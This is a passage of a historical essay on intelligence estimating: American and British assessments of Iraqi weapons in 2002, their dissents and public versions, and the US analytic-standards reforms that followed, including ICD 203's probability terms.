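In March 2026 the DNI, Tulsi Gabbard, repeated the condition but changed the forecast. She said Iran had technology it could use "to begin to develop" such a missile before 2035 (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). In their written assessment, the agencies judged that it could develop one by then (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Missile threat to grow exponentially over the next decade*). Gabbard added that the agencies would revise their judgment once they knew how much damage American strikes had done to Iran's missile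 industry. In November Iran's Revolutionary Guard announced that it had dropped its 2,000-kilometre limit on missile range. The International Business Times' *Iran's Revolutionary Guard Says It Lifted Its Limits on Ballistic Missile Range* (2026) reported no evidence that it had longer-range missiles.

### Complacency or a case for missile defence

Supporters of missile defence thought the commission had corrected an erroneous official judgment, as Spring (1998) wrote for the Heritage Foundation in *The Rumsfeld Commision Corrects Faulty Assesment*. The Washington Examiner, in its editorial *Heed the Rumsfeld Report* (1998), hoped that Iran's test would be the report's "exclamation point". The supporters were right on the narrower points that the agencies had stated their conclusion too confidently, missed the third stage and underrated the trade in missiles between North Korea, Iran and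 Pakistan.

Critics thought the commission had supplied an argument for a policy its sponsors already favoured. The Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise*, written after the invasion of Iraq, accused Rumsfeld of preferring unlikely worst cases to the considered views of professionals, and called the commission's predictions "dead wrong". The commission was not asked to recommend a response, and at least one member, Garwin, still opposed the defence the government was planning. But the Republicans who led Congress had created the commission because they disliked the 1995 estimate, and had good reason to expect a report on what hostile countries could do would help their case. In 1999 Congress made it national policy to deploy a missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. Rumsfeld became Defense Secretary again in 2001, and the first interceptors went into silos in Alaska in 2004,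 13 years before North Korea tested an ICBM.

Supporters can answer that a defence has to be ready before the threat arrives. That is a reasonable argument for building one early, but it depends on how likely the threat is, how soon it could come, and what else the money could buy. The Gates panel made a more accurate forecast than the commission and admitted more uncertainty than the agencies had, but it had much less influence on policy than the commission.

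## The American estimate on Iraqi weapons, 2002

In 1998 the Rumsfeld commissioners complained that analysts relied too heavily on what they could prove. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, but they could not prove either claim. Three agencies dissented on particular points, and later evidence supported each dissent. No agency dissented from the claim about chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong.

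### Three weeks in September

In September 2002 President George W. Bush was seeking authority from Congress to go to war with Iraq. The agencies had never written an NIE devoted to Iraqi weapons programmes, and four Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for one. The committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) gives the timetable. Senator Richard Durbin wrote to the DCI, George Tenet, on 9 September, and by the 12th Tenet had ordered the work. The officers in charge would have liked about three months. They pieced together a draft from existing agency papers, sent it out on the 23rd and held one all-day meeting with analysts on the 25th. The agency heads approved the estimate on 1 October.

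There was no time for the usual outside review. The vice chairman of the NIC thought it would have produced only an "amen chorus", because "there was nobody out there with different views".

The White House released the main judgments in July 2003, and they survive as *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002). The analysts wrote that:

- Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed.
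- Most agencies believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Unless someone stopped it, it would probably have a weapon within the decade.
- Its biological weapons programme was active in every key respect and mostly larger than before the 1991 Gulf War.
- It was developing a drone "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agent".

The 2002 National Intelligence Estimate expressed high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but low confidence in the agencies' ability to say when Saddam Hussein would use them or whether he would share them with al-Qaeda. It also acknowledged that the agencies lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes.

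### The aluminium tubes

When Bush took office, the agencies agreed that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme, according to *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, a New York Times investigation. Early in 2001 they learned that Iraq wanted to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy. CIA analysts decided that the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the form of uranium a bomb needs. In July 2001 they wrote that the tubes' dimensions matched a 1950s centrifuge design and were far more precise than any rocket required.

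The Energy Department, whose laboratories employ the government's nuclear experts, disagreed from the start that the tubes were meant for centrifuges. Its analysts pointed out that Iraq had long made an artillery rocket from tubes of the same alloy and diameter. Iraq had 160,000 of these tubes in 1989 and still had 66,737 in 1996. The walls were 3.3 millimetres thick, more than three times as thick as those of known aluminium centrifuges. A centrifuge of this alloy would work about half as well as the designs Iraq had pursued before 1991, so Iraq would need twice as many. The Iraqis had also asked for a protective coating that did not suit a centrifuge. Energy's analysts called the nuclear explanation "credible but unlikely".

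The CIA tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department's experts. One of its analysts later told Senate staff, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". In September 2002 the agency gave a stack of its own material to contractors, who endorsed its conclusion a day later without consulting the Energy Department. Tenet testified that he did not know about the dispute until that month, although the agencies had been arguing for almost a year and a half. The committee concluded that until then he could have given the president only the CIA's view.

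The CIA had some evidence for its view. The Senate Intelligence Committee accepted that the Iraqis had asked for more precise tubes than rockets usually need, and that they had used intermediaries to hide their purchases. But sanctions barred Iraq from importing any military goods, so it would have had to hide a purchase of rocket parts too.

### Three dissents

The Energy Department's dissent on the tubes was one bracketed sentence in the key judgments, with a longer argument at the back of the estimate. In the same sentence, the department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Its analysts had explained why in July 2002: Iraq was trying to buy magnets, Saddam had met his nuclear scientists, and Iraq might have sought uranium from Niger. The Senate committee later found that none of this showed a revived weapons programme. For instance, intelligence reports connected the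 magnets with missiles, and nobody had shown that the scientists Saddam praised were doing nuclear work.

Another reason may have been that the Energy Department did not want to come out before the war and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. One of the department's analysts said this to a presidential commission on the agencies' work on weapons of mass destruction. The commission, led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, reported in 2005.

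The agencies that believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme therefore disagreed about the evidence for it. CIA analysts said the tubes were the main part of their case, while Energy's analysts rejected the tubes and relied on the other evidence. Only four of the agencies involved weighed every kind of evidence, and they split two against two on the tubes and three to one on the programme as a whole. The phrase "most agencies" also included two organisations that mainly collected intercepts and satellite images.

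INR dissented on the whole nuclear judgment. It believed that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to maintain the relevant capabilities, but the activities it could see did not "add up to a compelling case" that Iraq had an integrated programme. It was unwilling to guess when such a programme had begun or to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. On the tubes, it agreed with Energy's experts and added two arguments of its own, that the Iraqis had ordered too many and had taken too little care to hide the purchases.

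This dissent filled two paragraphs at the end of the key judgments, and a note in the opening paragraph directed readers to it. INR's opinion that the reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" was much harder to find, because the claim was on page 24 and INR's objection was in an annex on page 84.

Air Force intelligence objected to the judgment about drones. It thought Iraq probably meant the new drones for reconnaissance because they were so small, though any drone could carry chemical or biological agents. The estimate's main text partly supported this view, because the analysts admitted they had no information linking the new drones to biological weapons.

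The Air Force appeared to dissent alone, but it had support from others. INR's drone analyst agreed with the footnote but did not join it, partly because of the rush and partly because the point "was out there" already. The Defense Intelligence Agency also agreed, but saw no need to join because it did not disagree with the main text. In November 2002, after Congress had voted, the agency and the Army both joined a similar Air Force footnote to another estimate. Carlin's warning that an agency's silence does not prove its agreement applies to both INR and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

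### The public version

On 4 October Tenet published an unclassified paper on the same subject. White House officials had wanted one since May, and the NIC finished it by adapting the new key judgments. The officer responsible told his staff to avoid the word "we", because he did not know whose name would be on the paper. In the classified text, the analysts had written "we judge" that every key part of the biological programme was active, and "we assess" that Iraq was again making chemical agents. The unclassified paper left out those words and presented both opinions as fact.

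The paper cut the dissents more heavily. It omitted INR's two paragraphs and the Air Force footnote, and it attributed the nuclear judgment to "most analysts". It reported that "some" specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons, without disclosing that these included the government's own nuclear experts.

NIC officials told the committee that they never revealed disagreements between agencies in public papers, because doing so could give the other country a cover story. That reason was weak in this case, because Iraq had already told inspectors that its tubes were for rockets.

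Mathews and Miller (2004) compared the two texts line by line in *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates*. The public paper added a phrase about biological attacks "potentially against the US Homeland" and omitted the judgment that Saddam was for now stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. Some cuts made the paper less alarming, such as removing a claim that Iraq probably had genetically engineered agents.

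Members of Congress could read the classified estimate in secure rooms. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond its five-page summary. The summary included the main dissents but left out Energy's technical case and INR's doubts about uranium. Bob Graham, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, read the full text and voted against the war. The House approved the use of force by 296 to 133 on 10 October, and the Senate approved it by 77 to 23 on 11 October.

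According to a 2006 National Journal article by Murray Waas, Bush's one-page summary of the estimate stated that most agencies connected the tubes with uranium enrichment, while INR and the Energy Department thought they were more likely meant for conventional weapons. In his State of the Union address in January 2003, Bush described the tubes as "suitable for nuclear weapons production" and did not mention the disagreement.

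### What the search teams found

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency returned to Iraq in November 2002 and investigated the tubes. They found a working rocket factory with 13,000 finished rockets. Many of the old tubes had corroded outdoors, which explained why the Iraqis wanted new ones with a protective coating. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported in March 2003 that there was no evidence the tubes were for anything but rockets. CIA analysts had suggested that Iraq was fooling the inspectors.

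After the invasion, the United States sent its own team, the Iraq Survey Group. The group's 2004 final report judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and ended its nuclear programme that year. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* summarises the group's conclusion that Iraq had no active programme but would probably have tried to rebuild one once sanctions ended. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) concluded that the evidence supported INR's dissent.

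| Judgment in the estimate | Dissent | Public paper | After the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical and biological weapons | None | Stated as fact, as in the classified text | No stockpiles or active production |
| It is rebuilding its nuclear programme | INR | "Most analysts" | Programme ended in 1991 |
| The tubes are for centrifuges | INR, Energy | "Some" disagree | They were for rockets |
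| The drones are probably for biological weapons | Air Force | "Most analysts" | They were for reconnaissance |

The Silberman-Robb commission found the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraqi weapons, though they were right that Iraq's missiles exceeded the permitted range.

### The judgment nobody disputed

In December 2000 the agencies wrote that they could not confirm whether Iraq had produced biological agents since the Gulf War, although they believed it still had old stocks. In October 2002 they wrote that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons. The evidence had improved much less than the change in wording suggested.

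The biological judgment depended mainly on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, an engineer who described mobile laboratories for making germs. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed on 95 reports. He admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up. The Senate Intelligence Committee reconstructed the chemical judgment as a chain of inferences. Analysts took a certain tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological activity. From this they inferred that Iraq might be moving chemical weapons, and from that they inferred renewed production and a stockpile of up to 500 tons. They did not carry the uncertainty of each step forward to the next.

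Analysts had reasons to be suspicious. Iraq had lied about its weapons before 1991, and its progress towards a bomb had then surprised the agencies. But the CIA's spies were told to find out where the weapons were, not whether they existed. Analysts thought informants who said there were none were lying or ignorant, and they took the shortage of evidence as proof of Iraqi deception, much as the Air Force had explained the missing missile bases in 1961. The committee called this "group think", the psychologist Irving Janis's term for people adjusting their opinions to fit a supposed consensus in their group. It found that nobody had used a red team or devil's advocate to question the assumption that the programmes were active. Congress tried to correct this with new legal requirements in 2004.

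Some individuals had doubts, but footnotes record the dissents of agencies. Only one American intelligence official, a Defense Department employee working at the CIA, had met Curveball before the war. On 4 February 2003, the day before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the evidence to the United Nations, this official warned a senior colleague against relying on Curveball. The colleague answered that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". The estimate was four months old by then, but the official said he had often raised his concerns with analysts before.

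### Pressure or presumption

The footnotes changed nothing, possibly because the administration had already made up its mind. The committee looked for analysts who had changed a judgment under pressure and found none. Vice President Dick Cheney visited the CIA between five and eight times, and those present said he asked questions but did not give instructions. Richard Kerr, a retired CIA officer who reviewed the prewar intelligence for Tenet, heard informal complaints about repeated questioning but concluded that nobody had altered a judgment because of it. James Clapper, who ran the satellite imagery agency in 2002 and so was not a neutral witness, told senators in 2010 that the cause was "ineptitude".

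These findings clear officials of dictating the estimate, but they do not settle whether politics affected it. Any analyst who gave in to pressure had little reason to say so, and the White House refused to give the committee the president's daily intelligence briefs. The Silberman-Robb commission, which also found no analyst who had done so, thought the atmosphere had discouraged scepticism. Its mandate did not cover how policymakers used the intelligence.

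Officials commissioned only one rival analysis, and it looked for a greater threat. Staff working for the Pentagon's policy chief re-examined reports on Iraq and al-Qaeda. In August 2002 they briefed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, accusing the agencies of underestimating the links. When CIA analysts invited one of them to put her objections in footnotes, she refused, saying she worked for a policy office. The group shared Team B's starting belief that the official view was too mild, but unlike Team B, it briefed White House officials without the CIA's analysts there to respond.

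Politics had the most effect on what the public heard. The Senate Intelligence Committee left that subject until 2008, when it published *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated*, with minority views attached. The committee's Democratic chairman, Jay Rockefeller, summarized the report by saying that the administration had "repeatedly presented intelligence as fact" when it was unsubstantiated or contradicted, a statement quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*. Rovner's account of leaders who want the agencies' public backing for a controversial policy fits the unclassified paper well.

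Pressure explains the error about chemical and biological weapons much less well. The agencies had already believed in the stockpiles when Clinton was president, and British assessors reached similar conclusions. INR felt free enough to dissent on the nuclear programme, but it accepted the stockpiles too. A senator who agreed with every dissent in the estimate would still have believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and wanted nuclear ones, which was probably enough for many in Congress to support the use of force. The nuclear claim mattered most to the argument that the danger was urgent, and the dissenters had given readers good reason to hesitate before accepting it.

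INR had more success when it could edit a text directly. In January 2003 it marked 38 claims in a draft of Powell's speech as weak or unsubstantiated, and Powell's team removed or corrected 28 of them, but the claim about the tubes stayed in. The White House staff who worked on the early drafts also thought the nuclear case was weak, according to the intelligence officer who dealt with them, and on 24 January they asked for more material. He faxed them passages from the October estimate, including the claim about African uranium that INR had called highly dubious.

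## Consensus drafting in Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee

The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which sends intelligence assessments to British ministers, issues one text that all its members accept, without dissenting footnotes. In 2002, British assessors were as wrong about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons as their American colleagues. Two British analysts objected in writing to the certainty of the claims about chemical weapons, which no American agency had disputed. Their objections never reached the full committee, and the public learned of them a year later, at an inquiry into another matter.

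### Who sits on the committee and who drafts

The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) dates from 1936 and belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the work of the government. In a written answer in June 2003, the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, described it as bringing together "the producers of intelligence and their main customer departments" (Hansard, 2003). The producers are the heads of the three intelligence agencies and of defence intelligence. The customers in 2003 were senior officials from the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence, the Home Office, the Treasury and the trade department. In the United States, by contrast, only intelligence agencies approve an estimate. The JIC also asks its members to alert their ministers to assessments that seem to call for action, so an official may help to agree a judgment and then advise on the response.

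The fullest account of how the system worked is the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), the report of a Committee of Privy Counsellors that met after the invasion of Iraq under Lord Butler, a retired head of the civil service. Its five members asked whether having so many powerful policy officials on the JIC threatened its objectivity. Every witness said it did not, and the inquiry found no sign that departments had pulled assessments towards their own policies. But it objected that the JIC's chairman ranked below several of its members, and recommended appointing someone "demonstrably beyond influence", probably in the last job of their career.

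The Assessments Staff, about 30 officials on loan from other departments, wrote the drafts, usually at the request of a policy department. Specialists from across the government then debated each draft in a Current Intelligence Group, and the JIC settled the text at its weekly meeting. Up to this point, the procedure was much like American coordination.

### The case for one text

Butler's committee examined several hundred JIC assessments and reported that they contained no minority reports or noted dissents. When the evidence was unclear, the JIC might describe more than one interpretation, but all the members had to agree that each was plausible, and the text did not identify who preferred which. The JIC could also refuse to issue a paper if the evidence was too thin.

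Witnesses told Butler's committee that ministers got little help from papers that balanced one possibility against another without reaching a conclusion. The JIC therefore gave its best answer in a list of key judgements and expressed its doubts through the wording and through warnings about the evidence. One advantage is that a doubt in the main text is hard to miss, whereas INR's doubts about African uranium were in an annex to the American estimate.

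Consensus drafting worked fairly well on the aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for making bomb fuel. In March 2002 the JIC wrote that the tubes could be suitable with some modifications, but that it had "no definitive intelligence" that Iraq wanted them for a nuclear programme. Butler's committee thought the JIC's nuclear assessments were thorough and balanced, and noted that the JIC had considered alternative explanations and admitted earlier mistakes.

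Expressing doubt through word choice works only if readers notice the wording and understand it. Butler's committee heard that some readers saw important distinctions between "intelligence indicates" and "intelligence shows", or between "we judge" and "we believe". It also heard that there was no agreed glossary and that drafters used their natural language. Kent's colleagues had the same trouble with "a serious possibility" in 1951. A reader who noticed a cautious verb couldn't tell whether it reflected a weak source or a compromise between departments, and didn't know whom to ask.

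### The dossier of September 2002

On 3 September 2002 Blair announced that the government would publish a dossier on Iraq's weapons. It appeared on 24 September with the JIC as its author, and was the committee's first public document. John Scarlett, the JIC's chairman, was in charge of the dossier.

Accounts of the dossier's purpose differ. Brian Jones, who headed the nuclear, biological and chemical branch of the Defence Intelligence Staff (DIS), wrote in the New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2006) that it was meant to prepare the ground for British participation in a probable war. Butler's committee thought the government wanted support for stronger action against Iraq, though not necessarily war. The broader Iraq Inquiry (2016), led by Sir John Chilcot, a former member of Butler's committee, concluded that the dossier was designed to "make the case" for urgent action to disarm Iraq.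 On any of these accounts, the JIC was writing for people who were advocating a policy.

The drafters relied heavily on an assessment of 9 September. The Assessments Staff had written it partly for military planners, who need to allow for the worst, and the dossier repeated its cautious assumptions without all of their warnings.

The best-known claim was that Iraq could deploy some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. It came from a Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) report whose source was quoting a senior Iraqi officer. According to the report, Iraqi forces needed 20 minutes on average, and 45 at most, to move munitions into place. The Assessments Staff thought this meant moving battlefield munitions from forward stores to nearby units. That would have been unremarkable, since a well-organised army might hope to do it faster. They left this interpretation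 out of both the assessment and the dossier, and some newspapers took the claim to cover ballistic missiles.

On 11 September SIS issued another report, from a new source whom it described as "on trial". He said that Iraq had accelerated production of chemical and biological agents and was building more facilities. SIS hoped he would soon provide much more, so it showed the report to only a few senior people. The next day its chief, Sir Richard Dearlove, told Blair about the source and said he was still unproven.

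The DIS, part of the Ministry of Defence, employed much of the government's expertise on these weapons, but Jones's branch did not receive the report. At an unminuted drafting meeting on 17 September, DIS staff objected that the intelligence they had seen did not support some of the statements about chemical and biological weapons. The SIS representative replied that very sensitive new intelligence did support them. Julian Miller, who ran the Assessments Staff and chaired the meeting, agreed with the SIS representative.

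The same day, Blair's communications director, Alastair Campbell, sent Scarlett suggestions for the text. Tony Cragg, the deputy head of the DIS, later agreed, when asked, that Scarlett had tightened the next draft in response to Campbell's points rather than the DIS's. Scarlett pointed out that Miller's meeting had discussed the DIS's comments before Campbell's arrived.

### What the analysts objected to

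Jones returned from leave on 18 September. The next day he sent a minute to his director, Paul Roper, with a copy to Cragg. On 20 September the chemical warfare expert in Jones's branch sent Roper a more detailed one. The Iraq Inquiry published both minutes. The table compares the government's wording with what the two men thought the evidence supported.

| Subject | Wording in the dossier or its draft | What the analysts would accept |
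|---|---|---|
| Chemical agent | Intelligence "shows" that production has continued | It has "probably" continued |
| Biological agent | "We know" that production has continued | More likely than for chemical agent, but not known |
| 45 minutes | Some weapons "are deployable" in that time | Intelligence "suggests" it; there is one source, and the type of weapon is unclear |
| Blair's foreword | Evidence establishes "beyond doubt" that Iraq still makes such weapons | Not on the evidence available to them |

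Jones later explained that his staff had seen no evidence of weapons being produced, tested or tried out in the field, which they would have expected if production had resumed. Roper recalled that when he asked Jones directly whether Iraq had weapons, Jones said that on balance he believed it did, but with less conviction than the draft implied. Jones's colleague told Roper that Iraq might still have a few hundred tonnes of old chemical agent that inspectors had not accounted for.

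The two analysts were also partly wrong, because Iraq had no such stocks. But their wording would have made clear to readers that the claim about new production was an inference.

### Where the memoranda went

Neither memorandum went beyond the DIS. Air Marshal Joe French, the head of the DIS and its representative on the JIC, agreed the dossier's text on 19 September, the day Jones wrote his memorandum. French told a later inquiry that he had seen Jones's memorandum and was still content with the text.

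The senior officials' explanations, most of which they gave to the Iraq Inquiry years later, show how each of them relied on somebody else:

- Roper had not read the SIS report. An SIS officer had told him about it by telephone, and he assumed that whoever made the final judgment would take it into account.
- Cragg had not read it either. He did not take Jones's minute to Scarlett because the drafters already knew that the DIS's scientists hadn't seen the report.
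- French had read the report and expected that the specialists would at least have heard the background to it.
- Scarlett had agreed with Miller that the DIS needed to see the report, and believed that this had happened. When the DIS's next comments did not mention the matter, he took silence as assent.

Jones explained his concerns in public in September 2003, while Lord Hutton, a judge, was investigating the death of David Kelly, a government weapons expert. The newspaper Dawn reported that Kelly had been publicly identified as the source of a BBC story that Blair's office had "sexed up" the dossier. Hutton concluded that Jones's superiors had considered his concerns but had not acted on them, and that the branch had wanted softer wording for the 45-minute claim but had not asked to remove it.

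### What the two inquiries concluded

Butler's committee found that Jones had been right about both chemical weapons and the 45-minute claim. It accepted that SIS had reason to protect a new source, but did not think this ruled out showing the source's report to a small number of DIS experts, who were among the few people in British intelligence able to judge whether it was technically credible. SIS withdrew that report as unreliable in July 2003, and later came to doubt the 45-minute report as well.

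The committee criticised consensus only mildly. It said the need to agree could lead to subtle wording that an "untutored or busy reader" might miss, and that some key judgements left out qualifications that appeared later in the text. It described a larger problem that had built up over a decade. Analysts remembered underestimating Iraq before 1991 better than they remembered their overestimates. They had good reasons for adopting worst-case figures, but later papers repeated the figures without explaining that they were worst cases. The Assessments Staff also had little scope to challenge such beliefs with formal methods.

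The Iraq Inquiry agreed that SIS should have shown the DIS the report, and added that Dearlove's personal intervention had given weight to a source nobody had properly evaluated. It found no evidence that other JIC members knew of the two memoranda, or that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text. It was more critical of the JIC over Blair's foreword, and thought the committee should have made clear that the evidence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing such weapons. Blair's office had asked for the committee's views on the foreword and expected it to raise any concerns. Nobody challenged the dossier's judgements before the invasion in March 2003.

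### Reforms since 2004

Butler's committee recommended that challenge become a routine part of assessment as well as an occasional formal exercise, and that outsiders sometimes review technical papers. It asked the JIC to state any serious limits of the evidence beside its key judgements. It also suggested a proper career structure for analysts, most of whom had until then been on short secondments. The committee noted that American confidence levels and dissents might keep readers from treating a judgement as too certain, but it did not ask the JIC to adopt them and instead asked the intelligence community to review its own conventions.

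Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee wanted the JIC's chairman to hear about any concern that an analyst had formally recorded, which would have put Jones's objection in front of Scarlett. The government replied that DIS rules already provided for telling the head of the DIS and his deputy. Both men had received Jones's minute, so that rule would not have helped him. Butler's committee wanted DIS civilians and the Assessments Staff to have access to the Staff Counsellor, who hears objections of conscience from members of the intelligence agencies in confidence. That might help someone who fears for their job, but Jones had already complained openly to his superiors. He needed to see the evidence, or to have someone on the JIC ask why he hadn't.

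The JIC changed the front page of its assessments soon after Butler reported. Scarlett told the Iraq Inquiry that every assessment now had a box beside the key judgements describing the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. The UK government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) set out how the government was carrying out Butler's other conclusions, and promised to keep the government's case separate from JIC assessments in any future publication.

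The government also created a Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) in 2005. The post is part of the Cabinet Office's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which says the holder now leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts across government. PHIA's common standards require assessments to be free of political influence, draw on all relevant sources and give full references for their judgments (PHIA, 2025).

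All-source analysts must also use a common scale of probability words. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a scale of seven ranges, each with its own terms, and a separate rating for analytical confidence. PHIA prefers words to exact percentages because most intelligence judgments do not come from numerical data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would look too precise. The scale is close to the one Kent tried to introduce in the 1950s, but it is now compulsory.

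With such a scale, Jones and the drafters could at least have given "probably" the same meaning when they argued over it. But if one department thinks an event almost certain and another gives it an even chance, they may still settle on "likely", and readers will see the same word they would have seen if everyone had agreed. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether analysts now challenge one another more, because the JIC rarely publishes its assessments.

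### The British and American records compared

| | American estimate, October 2002 | British assessments and dossier, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies: for centrifuges. INR and Energy dissented | Purpose uncertain |
| Chemical weapons | Iraq has them. No dissent | Iraq has them. Two DIS analysts doubted the evidence of new production |
| Doubters named in the secret text | INR, Energy, Air Force | None |
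| Doubters named in the public text | None | None |

The British text handled the aluminium tubes better, but the American text gave its cleared readers more information about who disagreed. Neither Bush nor Blair passed on the doubts he had received. Bush left the dispute over the tubes out of his speech. Blair received JIC assessments that described the intelligence as limited, but told Parliament that it was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

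An American-style footnote would not have helped Jones, because only the heads of agencies can enter one, and French, who would have had to do so, was satisfied with the text. The CIA's analysts had been in the same position over the Tallinn Line. Jones's branch also lacked access to evidence on its own subject, as the Energy Department's experts had in the case of the tubes, and a right to dissent is of little use to analysts who can't see the evidence.

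The difference matters more when an estimate is later investigated. Senate investigators could start from the American footnotes, which named the agencies that had doubted each claim, and ask why their views had carried so little weight. British investigators had to reconstruct the argument from internal minutes and interviews. In 2011, French told the Iraq Inquiry that he could not remember his discussions with Cragg and Roper.

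## Laws and directives requiring alternative analysis after 2004

Lord Butler's committee left British intelligence to review its own conventions, whereas the United States Congress put its remedies for the Iraq estimate into law. The *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which President Bush signed that December, created the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI), mainly in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Three short sections of the Act deal with the quality of analysis, and the DNI's office later turned their general terms into a standard for grading the agencies' work.

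### What the Act requires

Section 1017 gave the DNI 180 days to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that, "as appropriate", the agencies conduct alternative analysis, which the Act also calls red-team analysis. Congress did not specify how often the agencies should do it, who should do it or whether policymakers should see the results, so a DNI who commissioned one such exercise a year could claim to have complied.

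Section 1019 requires an official or office to ensure that finished analysis is timely, objective, independent of politics, based on all available sources and competently done. The official may supervise analysis in general but may not help write any particular paper. Each year the official picks topics and reviews the papers on them. The reviewers should check whether analysts described their sources properly, separated evidence from assumptions and included alternative analysis "where appropriate". The current text also requires an annual survey of intelligence staff about objectivity. The official may recommend improvements, but the section gives the official no power to withdraw or correct a paper.

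Section 1020 provides for an official, now called the Analytic Ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints of politicization, bias or poor method. The Ombuds can advise, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries. In January 2021 the Ombuds reported to the Senate on the analysis of foreign interference in the 2020 election. The section covers only analysts in the DNI's own office, but a later directive lets other analysts bring complaints if they have tried their own agency's procedures or believe those procedures would not keep the complaint confidential.

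The statutory rule on dissents in estimates dates from 1992, when Congress told the National Intelligence Council (NIC) to include agencies' alternative views "whenever the Council considers appropriate". The 2004 Act kept alternative views among the contents of an estimate but did not specify their length or placement. The 1992 wording allowed the NIC to omit a dissent, whereas Smith's 1950 rule let an agency head insist on a footnote. Agency heads still take footnotes, but they rely more on custom than on the statute. Neither the statute nor Smith's rule provides space for analysts who disagree with their own agency.

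Another part of the Act requires the DNI to ensure that agencies "regularly conduct competitive analysis" and that policymakers hear about differences in judgment.

The Silberman-Robb commission, which reported in March 2005, welcomed the Act's red teams and proposed adding a formal system of competing and even deliberately contrarian analysis, by groups "licensed to be troublesome". It cited Team B as a model to avoid, because contrarians should not always take the harder line. The commission also wanted ordinary analysts to consider rival hypotheses in their daily work. It proposed a long-term research unit under the NIC and "mission managers", who would each oversee one priority subject and encourage competing views on it. John Negroponte, the first DNI, appointed mission managers for Iran and North Korea.

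### Directive 203

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) first issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in June 2007. In January 2015 James Clapper, then the DNI, signed a replacement, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which applies to every analytic product of every agency. Its general standards closely follow section 1019, and the one on method has nine parts. Analysts should:

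- describe the quality and credibility of their sources
- express and explain uncertainty
- separate evidence from assumptions and judgments
- analyse alternatives
- address what matters to the reader
- argue clearly and logically
- explain whether a judgment has changed since the last paper
- make accurate judgments, without avoiding difficult ones for fear of being wrong
- use pictures and charts where they help

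Analysts must identify plausible rival hypotheses and assess each one's assumptions, likelihood or implications. They should also name indicators, which are observations that would make a rival hypothesis more or less likely. Analysing alternatives matters most when the evidence is uncertain or an unlikely event would have serious consequences. Both conditions applied to the 1962 estimate on Soviet missiles in Cuba, which gave no indicators.

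The requirement to tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies is easy to miss because it is the last sentence of the standard on changed judgments.

The directive also defines probability terms. Analysts may use either of the two sets below but must include a disclaimer if they mix them.

| First set | Second set | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
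| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

None of these terms is broad enough to cover the different odds that Kent's colleagues meant by "a serious possibility", but they can still cover smaller differences. Two agencies that put the odds of an event at 56 and 79 per cent can both sign a paper that calls it "likely".

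Confidence, unlike likelihood, concerns the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment, including the number and quality of sources. Someone who has examined a coin and found it fair can have high confidence that the chance of heads is even. Someone who has heard one rumour of a coup may think a coup likely but have low confidence in that opinion. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers tend to merge the two.

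### Marking one sentence

If an analyst wrote, "We have high confidence that Country X will probably test a long-range missile by 2028, according to a reliable source," an evaluator would find at least five faults in the sentence.

| Part of the sentence | Fault |
|---|---|
| "High confidence" and "probably" | Combines the quality of the evidence with the likelihood of the event |
| "A reliable source" | Gives no reason to trust the source, such as access or past accuracy |
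| "Will probably test" | Does not separate what the source reported from what the analyst inferred |
| No other explanation | Ignores rival hypotheses and the signs that would support them |
| No mention of earlier papers | Does not explain whether the judgment is new |

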